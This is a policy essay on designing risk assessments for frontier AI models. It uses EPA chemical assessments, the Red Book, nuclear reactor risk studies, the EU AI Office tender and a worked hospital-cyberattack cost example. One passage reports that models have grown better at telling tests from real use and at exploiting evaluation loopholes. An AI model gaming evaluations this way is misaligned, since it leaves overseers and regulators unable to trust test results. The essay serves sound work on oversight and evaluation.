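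Knowing the options also helps when experts disagree. Suppose half of them believe a hospital's defenders would stop the model completely, and the other half expect six extra attacks a year. The average is three, which none of the experts believes. In the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008; final edition 2009), a committee advising EPA warned against acting on such averages. It preferred to report each possibility with its probability and the option that would be best if it were true. Here, that means reporting an even chance that doing nothing is best and an even chance that identity checks are. Describing the disagreement this way also suggests that a test with active defenders would be a useful next step.

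The committee took seriously the objection that comparing several options adds analysis and delay. It replied that once assessors have a model for one option, adding others should take relatively little time. In the hospital case, a new option may need only a new value of *s*, although that value could be hard to find.

There is fairly little direct evidence that problem formulation helps. The National Academies' *Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same report, credits early planning with making assessments more useful and better accepted by decision-makers, but the support it cites comes from EPA's own publications. A later committee endorsed early planning in the Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013). That endorsement adds expert agreement, but not a comparison of planned and unplanned assessments.

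A precise question can also be the wrong one. The National Academies give the example of a regulator that could define the hazard as dioxins alone or as chlorine, which is present in thousands of related compounds. That choice matters a great deal to the chemical industry, and someone has to make it before the assessment starts. The hospital regulator makes a similar choice when it counts attacks on hospitals but not attacks on the companies that supply them.

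Some problems are better studied before regulators list options for addressing them. Under the US Clean Air Act, regulators have studied the health risks thoroughly before considering controls. Early tests of a new AI capability are similar, because a regulator that does not know what a model can do will struggle to list sensible safeguards. Ordering an exploratory test is then reasonable, as long as somebody uses the result to write a better question.

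### How close assessors and regulators should be

An assessor who knows the options also knows which answer the regulator would find convenient. In the early 1980s, after bitter disputes over chemicals such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, some people wanted to take risk assessment away from the US regulatory agencies. Congress asked for a study of the idea, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book.

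The Red Book committee recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and managing it. It wanted agencies to separate the scientific findings, and the judgements needed to interpret them, from the political, economic and technical considerations behind a regulation. Readers can then tell whether an agency declined to act because the risk was small or because the remedy was expensive.

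The committee acknowledged that assessment was not pure science. Toxicologists who have only seen the effects of high doses have to choose a mathematical model to estimate the effects of low ones, and the data may not show which model is right. The committee wanted agencies to settle such choices in general guidelines, which makes it harder to pick a model because it gives a welcome answer for a particular chemical.

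Assessors and officials could still talk to each other. The Red Book committee wrote that "communication in both directions is desirable", and it opposed moving assessment to a separate organisation because it thought this would make assessors less responsive to the agencies' priorities and deadlines. But it said little about what the two sides should discuss, or how to choose a question that would help with the decision. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) reports that D. Warner North, a member of the committee, later suggested that practice might have gone too far in separating the two.

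*Science and Decisions* argued that EPA put too much effort into analyzing risks and too little into comparing remedies. Traditionally, an agency that noticed a possible hazard first asked how likely and how serious the harm was. The report proposed that it start by asking what it could do about the hazard, including doing nothing, and which assessments would help it choose. The agency would then check whether the finished assessment contained enough information to distinguish between the options, and return to planning if it didn't.

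The committee said that isolating assessors from the decision their work was meant to support misinterpreted the Red Book. It still kept the conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. Officials can tell assessors what the options are, but the officials' preferences must not affect the calculations, and the assessors do not make the decision.

The committee argued that keeping analysts unaware of the choices doesn't stop a manager from ordering them to make the risk look smaller. It was responding to the concern critics might raise that telling analysts about the choices removes a useful separation between analysts and managers. As safeguards, it proposed clear roles, public information about assumptions, records of the process, and independent review of selected decisions each year.

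That deals with crude pressure better than with subtle bias. Suppose nobody gives the hospital assessor any instructions, but the assessor knows that one more cautious judgement would push *p₁* past 0.04 and trigger an expensive request. A dozen small judgements could all lean the same way without anyone noticing. The committee predicted that wider participation and more openness would reduce manipulation overall, and it recommended demonstration projects to try out the approach.

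The problem is probably worse for frontier AI. Chemical regulators had standard toxicity tests and at least some guidelines for interpreting them. Frontier AI has no agreed way to convert a capture-the-flag score into the chance of breaking into a hospital's network, so preferences can affect the answer more. It would be better to tell assessors the options and have them record their conversion assumptions before they see the scores. Keeping the options from them would not fix the problem and would make the assessment less useful.

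### The AI Office's technical-assistance tender

In spring 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a tender for outside help in monitoring general-purpose models and assessing their systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the value as €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Five lots cover types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* describes the sociotechnical risks as including societal disruption and the erosion of democratic processes. The sixth lot pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents.

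The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), lists similar tasks for the five risk lots, with the scope varying between them:

- workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and corresponding thresholds
- new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission
- existing public evaluations, fitted into the same framework
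- a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments
- complex evaluations on request, such as red teaming and uplift studies
- regular briefings on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways of drawing out a model's abilities

The workshops are a form of problem formulation, since their results are meant to guide later work on evaluations. The private tools should make it harder for a provider to train a model on the questions, but outsiders cannot check the tools. A common template could make it easier to compare assessments of different models, provided it leaves space for the caveats that tend to be dropped before the findings reach a minister's letter.

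The European Commission notice also states what the AI Office can do with the results. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. But the notice does not connect these measures to the thresholds. By the standard of *Science and Decisions*, the workshops should discuss the measures early. Evidence that justifies asking for better monitoring may be too weak to justify restricting a model, so the contractors need to know which measure their evidence is meant to support.

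Two winning teams announced their contracts in February 2026. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN lot, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN threats and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it does red teaming.

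SecureBio (2026) plans to spend three years fitting existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and writing new ones for threats those tests miss. It will also compare models with human experts, which makes the scores easier to interpret. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly is more worrying if virologists answer 20% correctly than if they answer 80%. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI, an early sign that the pool of contractors is small.

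Technopolis Group, a consultancy, works on sociotechnical risks with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists a risk-modelling approach, a technical compliance toolkit and a monitoring framework among the planned products. The project began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

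These announcements describe planned work, not findings. The timing is awkward because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, seven months after Technopolis started work and more than two years before Technopolis is due to finish. An early threshold could help the Office with its first cases, even if the contractors later have to revise it. Split equally, the modest budget would give each of the six lots about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year for three years, to cover workshops, new tests, briefings and any red teaming the Office requests.

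### Building thresholds together

Joint workshops should make the AI Office more likely to use the results. Its staff know what the law allows and what evidence a provider would challenge, so they can flag a threshold that would be useless in practice before anyone builds a test around it. They will also understand the assumptions behind the number, which are hard to learn from a finished report. But as with the Joint Research Centre's studies, close contact does not guarantee that outsiders can trace the result.

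The danger comes from mixing the question of how much harm is acceptable with the question of what test result corresponds to that much harm. The regulator has good reason to influence the first, but it should leave the second to the evidence.

In the hospital example, suppose the assessor estimates that a model solving 40 of the 100 capture-the-flag tasks would cause one extra attack a year, a model solving 50 would cause two, and a model solving 60 would cause three. If the limit is two extra attacks a year, the threshold is 50 tasks. An official who thinks this threshold will apply to too many models can move it to 60 by raising the limit to three, but must then defend accepting another attack on a hospital each year. If the official instead persuades the assessor that a model solving 60 tasks would cause only two attacks, the threshold also moves to 60, and no one has to defend a higher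 limit.

Conversely, an official who wants a stricter rule could push the assessor to treat 40 tasks as equivalent to two attacks. Either change might be right if new evidence supports it. To tell whether a change came from evidence or pressure, an outsider needs to see the limit, the conversion from score to harm, and the reasons for any change to either. The AI Office could publish those without revealing its private test questions.

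Under the CBRN contract, FAR.AI expects its consortium to provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, so the same team may help choose a threshold, build the test for it and report whether a model has crossed it. This keeps the work consistent, but an error in the original risk model could affect all three steps. The Red Book committee recommended independent scientific review of major assessments. Here, a review would be most useful straight after the workshops, before the contractors have spent most of their budget on tests.

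### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

How many extra attacks a year are acceptable depends on how people weigh the harm against the model's benefits and the cost of safeguards, and on how cautious they want to be when the estimates are poor. No experiment can show that two are acceptable and three are not. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call regulators the most legitimate actors to define such limits. The three worked at GovAI, now a subcontractor on the CBRN lot, so their argument is likely to be familiar in at least one set of workshops.

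Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. In the hospital example, the risk threshold is two extra attacks a year and the capability threshold is 50 solved tasks. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

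Companies already set their own risk thresholds, and at the 2024 Seoul summit 16 of them promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Companies know their models well and can act faster than a regulator. But a company earns the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the harm, so it should not have the final say on how much harm is acceptable. A contractor doesn't have that conflict of interest, but like the company, it has no public mandate.

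Regulators set numerical limits in other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive thought every industry needed clarity about the limits. It did not think the nuclear limits should apply to all of them, because people may tolerate some risks more readily than others.

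Frontier AI regulators can copy the practice of stating a limit but should not expect the same precision. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times to learn how often it fails, but the number of attacks on hospitals depends on the choices of criminals, who may change their methods as soon as the defences improve.

The AI Act requires measures to be proportionate to the severity and probability of a risk, but it does not define how many deaths or how much damage would be too much. If the AI Office does not choose a limit openly, workshop participants may choose one by accident when they pick a test score. Alternatively, the assessor could estimate the harm at several levels and let officials decide which is tolerable. The National Academies describe this approach for chemicals, citing earlier work on arsenic in drinking water, and note that it lets decision-makers explain their values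 clearly. For the hospital regulator, the assessor would report one extra attack at 40 tasks, two at 50 and three at 60, without recommending any of these levels.

If nobody sets a limit in advance, the argument about what is acceptable starts after the result is known. A provider facing an estimate of three extra attacks can say that three is tolerable, and a regulator that wants to avoid a dispute can agree. A limit of two makes that harder, but it also gives the provider a reason to argue that the true figure is 1.8. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this incentive to produce low estimates. Arguing about the estimate is still better than arguing about what is tolerable, because more testing can help settle whether the figure is 1.8 or 3.

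A risk threshold does not have to trigger an automatic ban. Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and crossing one could lead to further tests or a formal review before any legal step. Even a threshold that only triggers a review would give officials a common reference point. The letters that UK ministers and Ofcom sent about Mythos Preview cited no such threshold and described the model's progress in different terms, so a company that received both could not tell which description to act on.

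## Splitting the work into stages that fit the decision dates

The hospital regulator asked for its answer three weeks before the planned release. By then an assessor could probably finish a batch of automated tests, but not a study of how the model fares against a network with people defending it. A staged assessment delivers the work in parts, each timed to a decision and each able to change what happens next. For the hospital regulator, which wants to act if the chance of more than two extra attacks a year is above one in three, it might look like this:

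| Stage | Product | Decision it can support | Rule for going on or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping, a few days | A two-page plan with the options, the dates and the evidence that already exists | Whether to order any tests | Stop if no plausible result would change what the regulator does |
| Quick screening, one to two weeks | A score on automated tests and a rough estimate of the chance of exceeding the limit | Whether to ask for identity checks as a temporary measure | Stop if the chance is below 5%; otherwise go on, with identity checks in place if it is above one in three |
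| Full assessment, several months | A narrower estimate from tests with active defenders, and evidence on whether identity checks work | Whether to keep, replace or lift the temporary measure | Stop when more work could not change the choice, or when the decision date arrives |
| Scheduled update, every three months | One page on what has changed and whether the conclusion still holds | Whether to reopen the case | Return to screening if the model or its safeguards have changed; end when the model leaves use |

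The figures are invented. A regulator should choose its own before the first result comes in, because an assessor paid for each stage has little reason to recommend stopping, and officials who have already asked for safeguards may not want to hear that the model was harmless.

The assessor may need to start preparing the full assessment while the screening is still running, because recruiting experts and building a defended test network take time. If the screening then clears the model, the regulator loses the money spent on preparation but keeps a test network it can use on the next model.

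### What a delay costs

Suppose a model will be in use for 12 months and has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it does 10 units of harm a month. A safeguard costs 4 units a month and prevents all of that harm. The regulator switches the safeguard on only if an assessment gives it a reason to, and the assessments are free.

Without a safeguard, the expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units a month, or 36 over the year. Keeping the safeguard on all year would cost 48 units, so leaving it off is a sensible default.

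Now suppose the regulator adds a quick test at month 1 that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous. The test gives a warning with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. After a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. The expected harm is then 6.3 units a month, which is more than the safeguard costs, so the regulator switches it on. Without a warning, the chance of danger is only about 10%, so the safeguard stays off. The average monthly cost after the test is 0.38 × 4 for safeguards plus 0.06 × 10 for harm from dangerous models the test misses, or 2.12 units.

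After a perfect assessment, the regulator uses the safeguard only on dangerous models, at an average cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 a month.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 12 × 3 | 36 |
| Quick test at month 1 | 3 + 11 × 2.12 | 26.3 |
| Perfect assessment at month 6 | 6 × 3 + 6 × 1.2 | 25.2 |
| Both | 3 + 5 × 2.12 + 6 × 1.2 | 20.8 |

The quick test is wrong one time in five and still does almost as well as a perfect assessment that arrives five months later. Any of these changes would put it ahead:

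- The quick test is right more than about 82% of the time.
- The perfect assessment slips to month 7, which raises its cost to 27.0.
- The developer replaces the model after 10 months, when the quick test costs 22.1 and the perfect assessment 22.8.
- The default is to keep the safeguard on until an assessment clears the model. The quick test then costs 27.3 and the perfect assessment 31.2.

Doing both stays cheapest in all four cases, as expected when information is free. If the assessments aren't free, the full one is worth adding to the quick test only if it costs less than 5.5 units, and the quick test is worth adding to the full one only if it costs less than 4.4. The quick test is also useless when the initial probability that a model is dangerous is below one in seven. Even after a warning, the expected harm would be smaller than the cost of the safeguard, so the regulator would do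 nothing whatever the result.

Running the full assessment after a quick test saves 5.5 units. About 3.4 of these come from lifting the safeguard on harmless models, and 2.2 come from catching dangerous models that the test missed. A regulator that never lifts its temporary safeguards therefore loses most of the full assessment's benefit.

The example assumes that the regulator can add a safeguard after release. This assumption fails if the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall them. An assessment of such a model can prevent the harm only if it is finished before release.

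### Chemical assessments that took decades

EPA created its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985 to record the agency's position on how chemicals affect human health. EPA's regulatory offices combine IRIS values with exposure estimates to set air and water standards and to plan the clean-up of polluted sites.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the programme's slowness for years. According to GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2008), 70 assessments were in progress in December 2007. Of these, 48 had been under way for more than five years, including 12 for more than nine. EPA had finished only four in the previous two fiscal years, although its survey of users had suggested a need for 50 a year. The number of staff had grown from 8 to 37 since 2000, so a lack of staff was not the whole explanation.

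GAO found several causes. The White House budget office had begun sending drafts to other federal agencies for comment, including some, such as the Defense Department, that might have to pay for clean-ups if EPA found a chemical harmful. Twelve of the 16 drafts that had completed the first of these reviews had spent six months or more in it. The budget office kept the comments secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a draft had been changed for scientific or self-interested reasons.

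The science had also become more complicated, and members of Congress intervened in controversial cases. EPA caused some of the delay itself by suspending assessments to wait for new studies and by requiring new analyses of uncertainty before it had written guidance on how to do them. Nobody worked on the chloroform assessment for at least two years after its manager retired.

These delays made each other worse. When an assessment stalls, its literature review goes out of date, so staff have to read the new studies, revise the draft and send it through the reviews again. Experienced people leave in the meantime. GAO called this a "domino effect" and noted that in some cases the work essentially had to start over.

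GAO's remedy was to base each assessment on the best science available at the time, with exceptions for unusually important studies, and to announce assessments early enough for researchers to finish relevant work first. In the worked example, each month spent waiting for the perfect assessment loses 1.8 units (3 minus 1.2). Waiting for a new study is worthwhile only if the study is informative enough to make up for that loss.

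Twelve years later, little had improved. GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2020) counted 15 assessments in development, 13 of them still at the first of seven steps. Between December 2018 and June 2020, EPA pushed back the expected date of its draft on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, by more than three years, from early fiscal year 2021 to the second quarter of fiscal year 2024. Some states had stopped waiting and written their own toxicity values, which often differed from those of IRIS and from one another.

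The programme had committed to improvements starting in 2011, according to GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2019), and it now published its plans and methods for comment before drafting. Several EPA offices praised the change, but officials in one told GAO that it had lengthened assessments. According to the law firm Bergeson and Campbell, the division responsible for IRIS concluded in 2023 that it had too few resources and that the gap between demand and output would widen.

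IRIS had seven steps, but it was not a staged assessment in the sense used here, because regulators had to wait for the last step to get a toxicity value that EPA stood behind. During the first step, EPA staff wrote a full draft with toxicity values but published only a plan and a description of methods, neither of which showed how toxic the chemical was. A provisional value with a wide range, published in the first year, might have supported some decisions while the work continued.

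The reassessment of formaldehyde, which people breathe in at home and at work, shows how these problems add up. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety* gives several of the dates:

- **1989–90:** EPA derives its first values for inhaled formaldehyde.
- **2000s:** After pressure from members of Congress, EPA postpones a new assessment for years to wait for an update to a study of exposed people.
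- **2010:** EPA publishes a draft.
- **2011:** The National Research Council reviews the draft and finds "recurring methodologic problems".
- **2014:** EPA starts revising it.
- **2017:** EPA hires the National Academies to review the next version.
- **2018:** EPA suspends the assessment.
- **2021:** EPA revives it, a decision that the Environmental Defense Fund's *In a Win for Public Health, EPA Restores Assessment of Toxic Formaldehyde* welcomed.
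- **2024:** EPA publishes the final assessment, 34 years after the old values.

EPA has since proposed recalculating formaldehyde's risks without the IRIS values. The California Attorney General objected that the proposal would almost double the concentration EPA considers safe to inhale for short periods, and that EPA had not justified rejecting its own science.

EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, explains the delays differently. In an April 2026 memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, he moved the work back to the regulatory offices. He argued that a single programme could not produce values to suit every law EPA enforces, that the offices' staff had little or no part in developing the assessments, and that adapting the results afterwards had delayed some standards. Better scoping might have prevented this, but GAO reported that IRIS staff did consult the regulatory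 offices when they scoped an assessment. Fotouhi and GAO may be describing different periods or different offices.

The memo is also part of a political dispute about how strict EPA's limits should be. ProPublica reported that EPA had already reassigned most of the programme's scientists. It also reported that EPA had not published IRIS's assessment of PFNA, a long-lasting "forever chemical". IRIS had completed that assessment in April 2025, so faster science would not have helped.

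Delay matters more for AI assessments than for chemical ones. Formaldehyde is the same substance it was in 1990, so an assessment that takes 20 years can still be useful, but few people will still be using an AI model five years after its release. But AI assessors can run a useful automated test in a week or two, and toxicologists often have no equivalent.

### The International AI Safety Report and the evidence dilemma

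Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific account of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The resulting *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes no policy recommendations. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

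The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used evidence published before December 2025. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Two months after publication, Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in some of its attempts. AISI had estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The tasks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a minister who relied on the February edition in April would have had an outdated idea of what the best models could do.

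The Report's team had already seen that a yearly edition was too slow for some purposes, so it issued two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025. The first covered capabilities and what they mean for risk, and the second covered technical safeguards and risk management. The yearly edition suits slow decisions, such as writing a law or setting a research budget, and its long review by governments, companies and outside experts makes it harder to dismiss. A short update can alert officials to an important change, but it has less room to explain how certain the finding is. Neither format is designed for deciding what to do about a particular model.

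Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may introduce ineffective or harmful rules that prove hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

A regulator that waits a year may get more data but still lack conclusive evidence, because the newer data may be less reliable. According to the Report, models have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

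Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for evidence can become a way to delay action, as when the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used them to put off regulation. They accept that policy needs evidence, but say that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study, and that companies hold much of the relevant information. They want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Casper also helped write the 2026 Report, so the critics and the people who describe the dilemma are not opposing groups.

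IRIS gives this argument some support, since EPA spent years waiting for one more study of formaldehyde. But such demands also come from outside industry. In 2007, EPA was ready to publish a new assessment of dibutyl phthalate, a chemical used in cosmetics and toys, that would have allowed more exposure than before. It suspended the work after questions from Congress and from an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, which thought the analysis should consider exposure to several similar chemicals at once. The group's point was scientifically reasonable, but it probably delayed the new assessment by many years.

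Staging makes the dilemma less severe because a regulator can take a mild, reversible step on weak evidence, such as a request for identity checks that can lapse in six months, and save stricter steps for later. It helps less with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a new law or a developer's decision to publish a model's weights.

### Thirty days with an unreleased model

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but called it off hours beforehand. The draft, published in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The version he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reduced the maximum to 30 days.

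In the order's first stage, agencies measure a model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". In the second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model and work with officials to choose which partners get it early. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement. Ten days after the order, however, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

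Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had secured the shorter period while others were pushing for mandatory testing. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The lobbying firm BGR expected some disagreement about the period's length but considered a voluntary framework a workable start (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

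Thirty days is enough for a round of automated tests like AISI's. Full red teaming or a human study could take most of that period, so an assessor who starts on the first day might finish one such study but have little time left to test the developer's fixes. Ninety days would have allowed for a second round. But the review is voluntary, and 30 days of access to most new models is more useful than a 90-day review that companies refuse. The 30 days is also a maximum, so a developer that gives the government three days still complies with the order.

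In the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets the model. Press accounts, including CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, often describe the 30 days simply as the time before release. If the partners have the model to themselves for six weeks, the government could have more than two months between first access and public release, long enough for a fuller assessment if the developer lets the testers continue.

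In the worked example, moving the quick test from month 1 to just before release lowers the expected cost from 26.3 to 25.4, because the regulator no longer spends a month without information. That gain depends on someone acting on the result. The order does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". But CBS News reported that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results, so outsiders cannot judge whether the review changed anything.

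### Problems that staging creates

People can become attached to an early result. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Officials have better information and more time than those participants, but they also have reasons to stand by a number they have already defended in public.

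If officials in the worked example always keep to the quick test's result and ignore the full assessment, the two-stage plan costs 26.3 instead of 20.8, which is worse than skipping the quick test and waiting until month 6. But waiting becomes the better plan only if they ignore the full assessment more than about 80% of the time. The danger that officials will stick with the early result is therefore a weak argument against an early test. It is a better argument for making temporary measures expire unless officials renew them. However, if the full assessment runs as late as IRIS assessments did, a useful safeguard may lapse before anyone knows whether it is needed.

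Updates are easy to ignore. Between 2001 and 2003, EPA checked the scientific literature on 460 chemicals in the IRIS database and found new information that might affect the assessments of 287 of them. GAO reported that by 2007 EPA had started to reassess only a few. EPA did not have the capacity to redo the rest. An AI regulator that orders quarterly updates should therefore set aside money for the new tests that some of them will require. An update is also harder to ignore if it begins with whether the earlier decision still stands and names an official who has to reply.

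The model may also change between stages. Sacks wrote that the June order should apply to models with a large jump in hacking ability, not to incremental new versions. The order makes no such exception, and small steps can add up. Suppose a model solves 44 of the hospital assessor's 100 tasks at screening, and the developer then releases three updates that each enable it to solve 4 more. No single update looks like a jump, but the model now solves 56 tasks, which is past the threshold of 50. The regulator can catch this cumulative change by comparing each new version with the last assessed version instead of the one just before it.

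Sometimes the developer replaces the model altogether. If that happens at month 6 in the worked example, the perfect assessment arrives just as the model leaves use, too late to reduce the cost, while the quick test has already cut it from 18 to 13.6. The AI Office's contractors work for about three years, and many models will be replaced in that time. They can save some of the effort by designing the full assessment for reuse, so that the defended network, the expert panel and the human comparison scores are ready for the next model.

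## How much scientific rigour a decision needs

A quick test that is right four times in five can justify a temporary safeguard but is a poor basis for taking a model off the market. Before ordering an assessment, a regulator has to decide how much rigour its intended action requires and which kind of rigour to pay for.

### The parts of rigour

Validity means that a test measures the risk the regulator cares about. The hospital assessor's 100 capture-the-flag tasks measure skill at breaking into undefended systems. If hospital staff would notice and stop most of those attacks, the assessor can run the tasks perfectly and still overstate the danger.

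A result is reproducible if another competent team would get about the same answer. If ten laboratories each ran the tasks and found 60 solved, the score would be reproducible but no more valid. Their estimates of extra attacks on hospitals would differ more, because each laboratory would choose its own assumptions. Nuclear engineers have the same problem. In 1984, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, surveyed their methods in its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document*. The document warned that two analysts starting from the same data and models could differ by a factor of three or more on the chance of a reactor core melting.

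An assessor's uncertainty ranges are well calibrated if they contain the true value as often as stated. For example, about nine in ten of the 90% ranges should contain it. If only five in ten do, the ranges are too narrow, even if the central estimates are right on average.

Independent reviewers are people who did not do the work and gain nothing from the answer. They can check the reasoning only if they can follow the calculation.

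Repeatability and realism can conflict. Automated tasks are easy to repeat but unlike real attacks. Expert red teaming is more realistic, but a second team would try different tricks and might get a different result.

### How process quality differs

Process quality concerns how people carried out the work, including whether they documented each step, met the deadlines, gave the company a right of reply and published the result. An assessment can do well on all of these and still be wrong. Suppose the hospital assessor documents every run, delivers on time, answers the company's comments and publishes the score of 60. If the tests included no defenders, the regulator still doesn't know how many hospitals are at risk.

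Assessors most often sacrifice rigour for process to meet a deadline. An assessor who is running late can drop the test with active defenders and still deliver on time. Conversely, four more months of testing could greatly improve the estimate but delay it until after the release decision. Private test questions, such as those the AI Office has ordered, involve a similar trade-off because they protect validity but stop outsiders from repeating the test.

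A good process can also improve the science. Documentation lets a second team repeat the work, and a right of reply gives the people who know the AI model best a reason to look for mistakes. But officials can check a deadline much more easily than a risk model, so they may be tempted to fill a contract with process requirements and assume that these will produce good science.

### The Reactor Safety Study

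The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) had a sound method but a badly misleading summary. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned it in 1972.

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published an estimate that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, but it had no reliable figure for how likely such an accident was. A 1965 update estimated even worse consequences, and the AEC did not publish it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how senators, environmental agencies and lawyers for antinuclear groups then pressed for answers. AEC leaders hoped that a study with probabilities would show the public that such accidents were extremely unlikely.

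The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, who warned that the results would lack precision. AEC commissioner James Ramey added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, such as those from cars and elevators. According to Wellock, this section became the executive summary. The commission therefore wanted from the start both to find out how safe reactors were and to reassure people about them.

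The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem such as a leak and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. With both, engineers can use the failure rates of pumps and valves, which fail often enough to measure, to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

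Here is a small example with invented numbers. A reactor has a small leak once in 100 years, and emergency cooling must then start. Either of two pumps is enough, and each fails 1 time in 100. Both use the same power supply, which fails 1 time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, the fault tree gives a probability of no cooling of

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002.

But a single mistake can disable both pumps. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of workers maintaining both pumps incorrectly. If one pump failure in ten has a shared cause like this, the chance of losing both pumps rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the chance of no cooling rises to about 0.0012. The event tree adds the containment building, which in this example fails to hold the radioactivity in 1 core melt out of 10.

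| What follows the leak | Chance per year if the pumps fail independently | Chance per year if one pump failure in ten disables both |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts, building holds | 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 94,000 |
| Core melts, building fails | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 850,000 |

A single overlooked connection makes both accidents about six times as likely.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Atomic Energy Commission commissioned it, but Congress had replaced that agency with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by the time the final version appeared. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Commercial reactors of the type it examined had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt, but that record alone could rule out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year (with 95% confidence). The study's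 estimate was 300 times lower, and the whole difference came from its event trees and fault trees, which map how component failures could combine to cause a melt.

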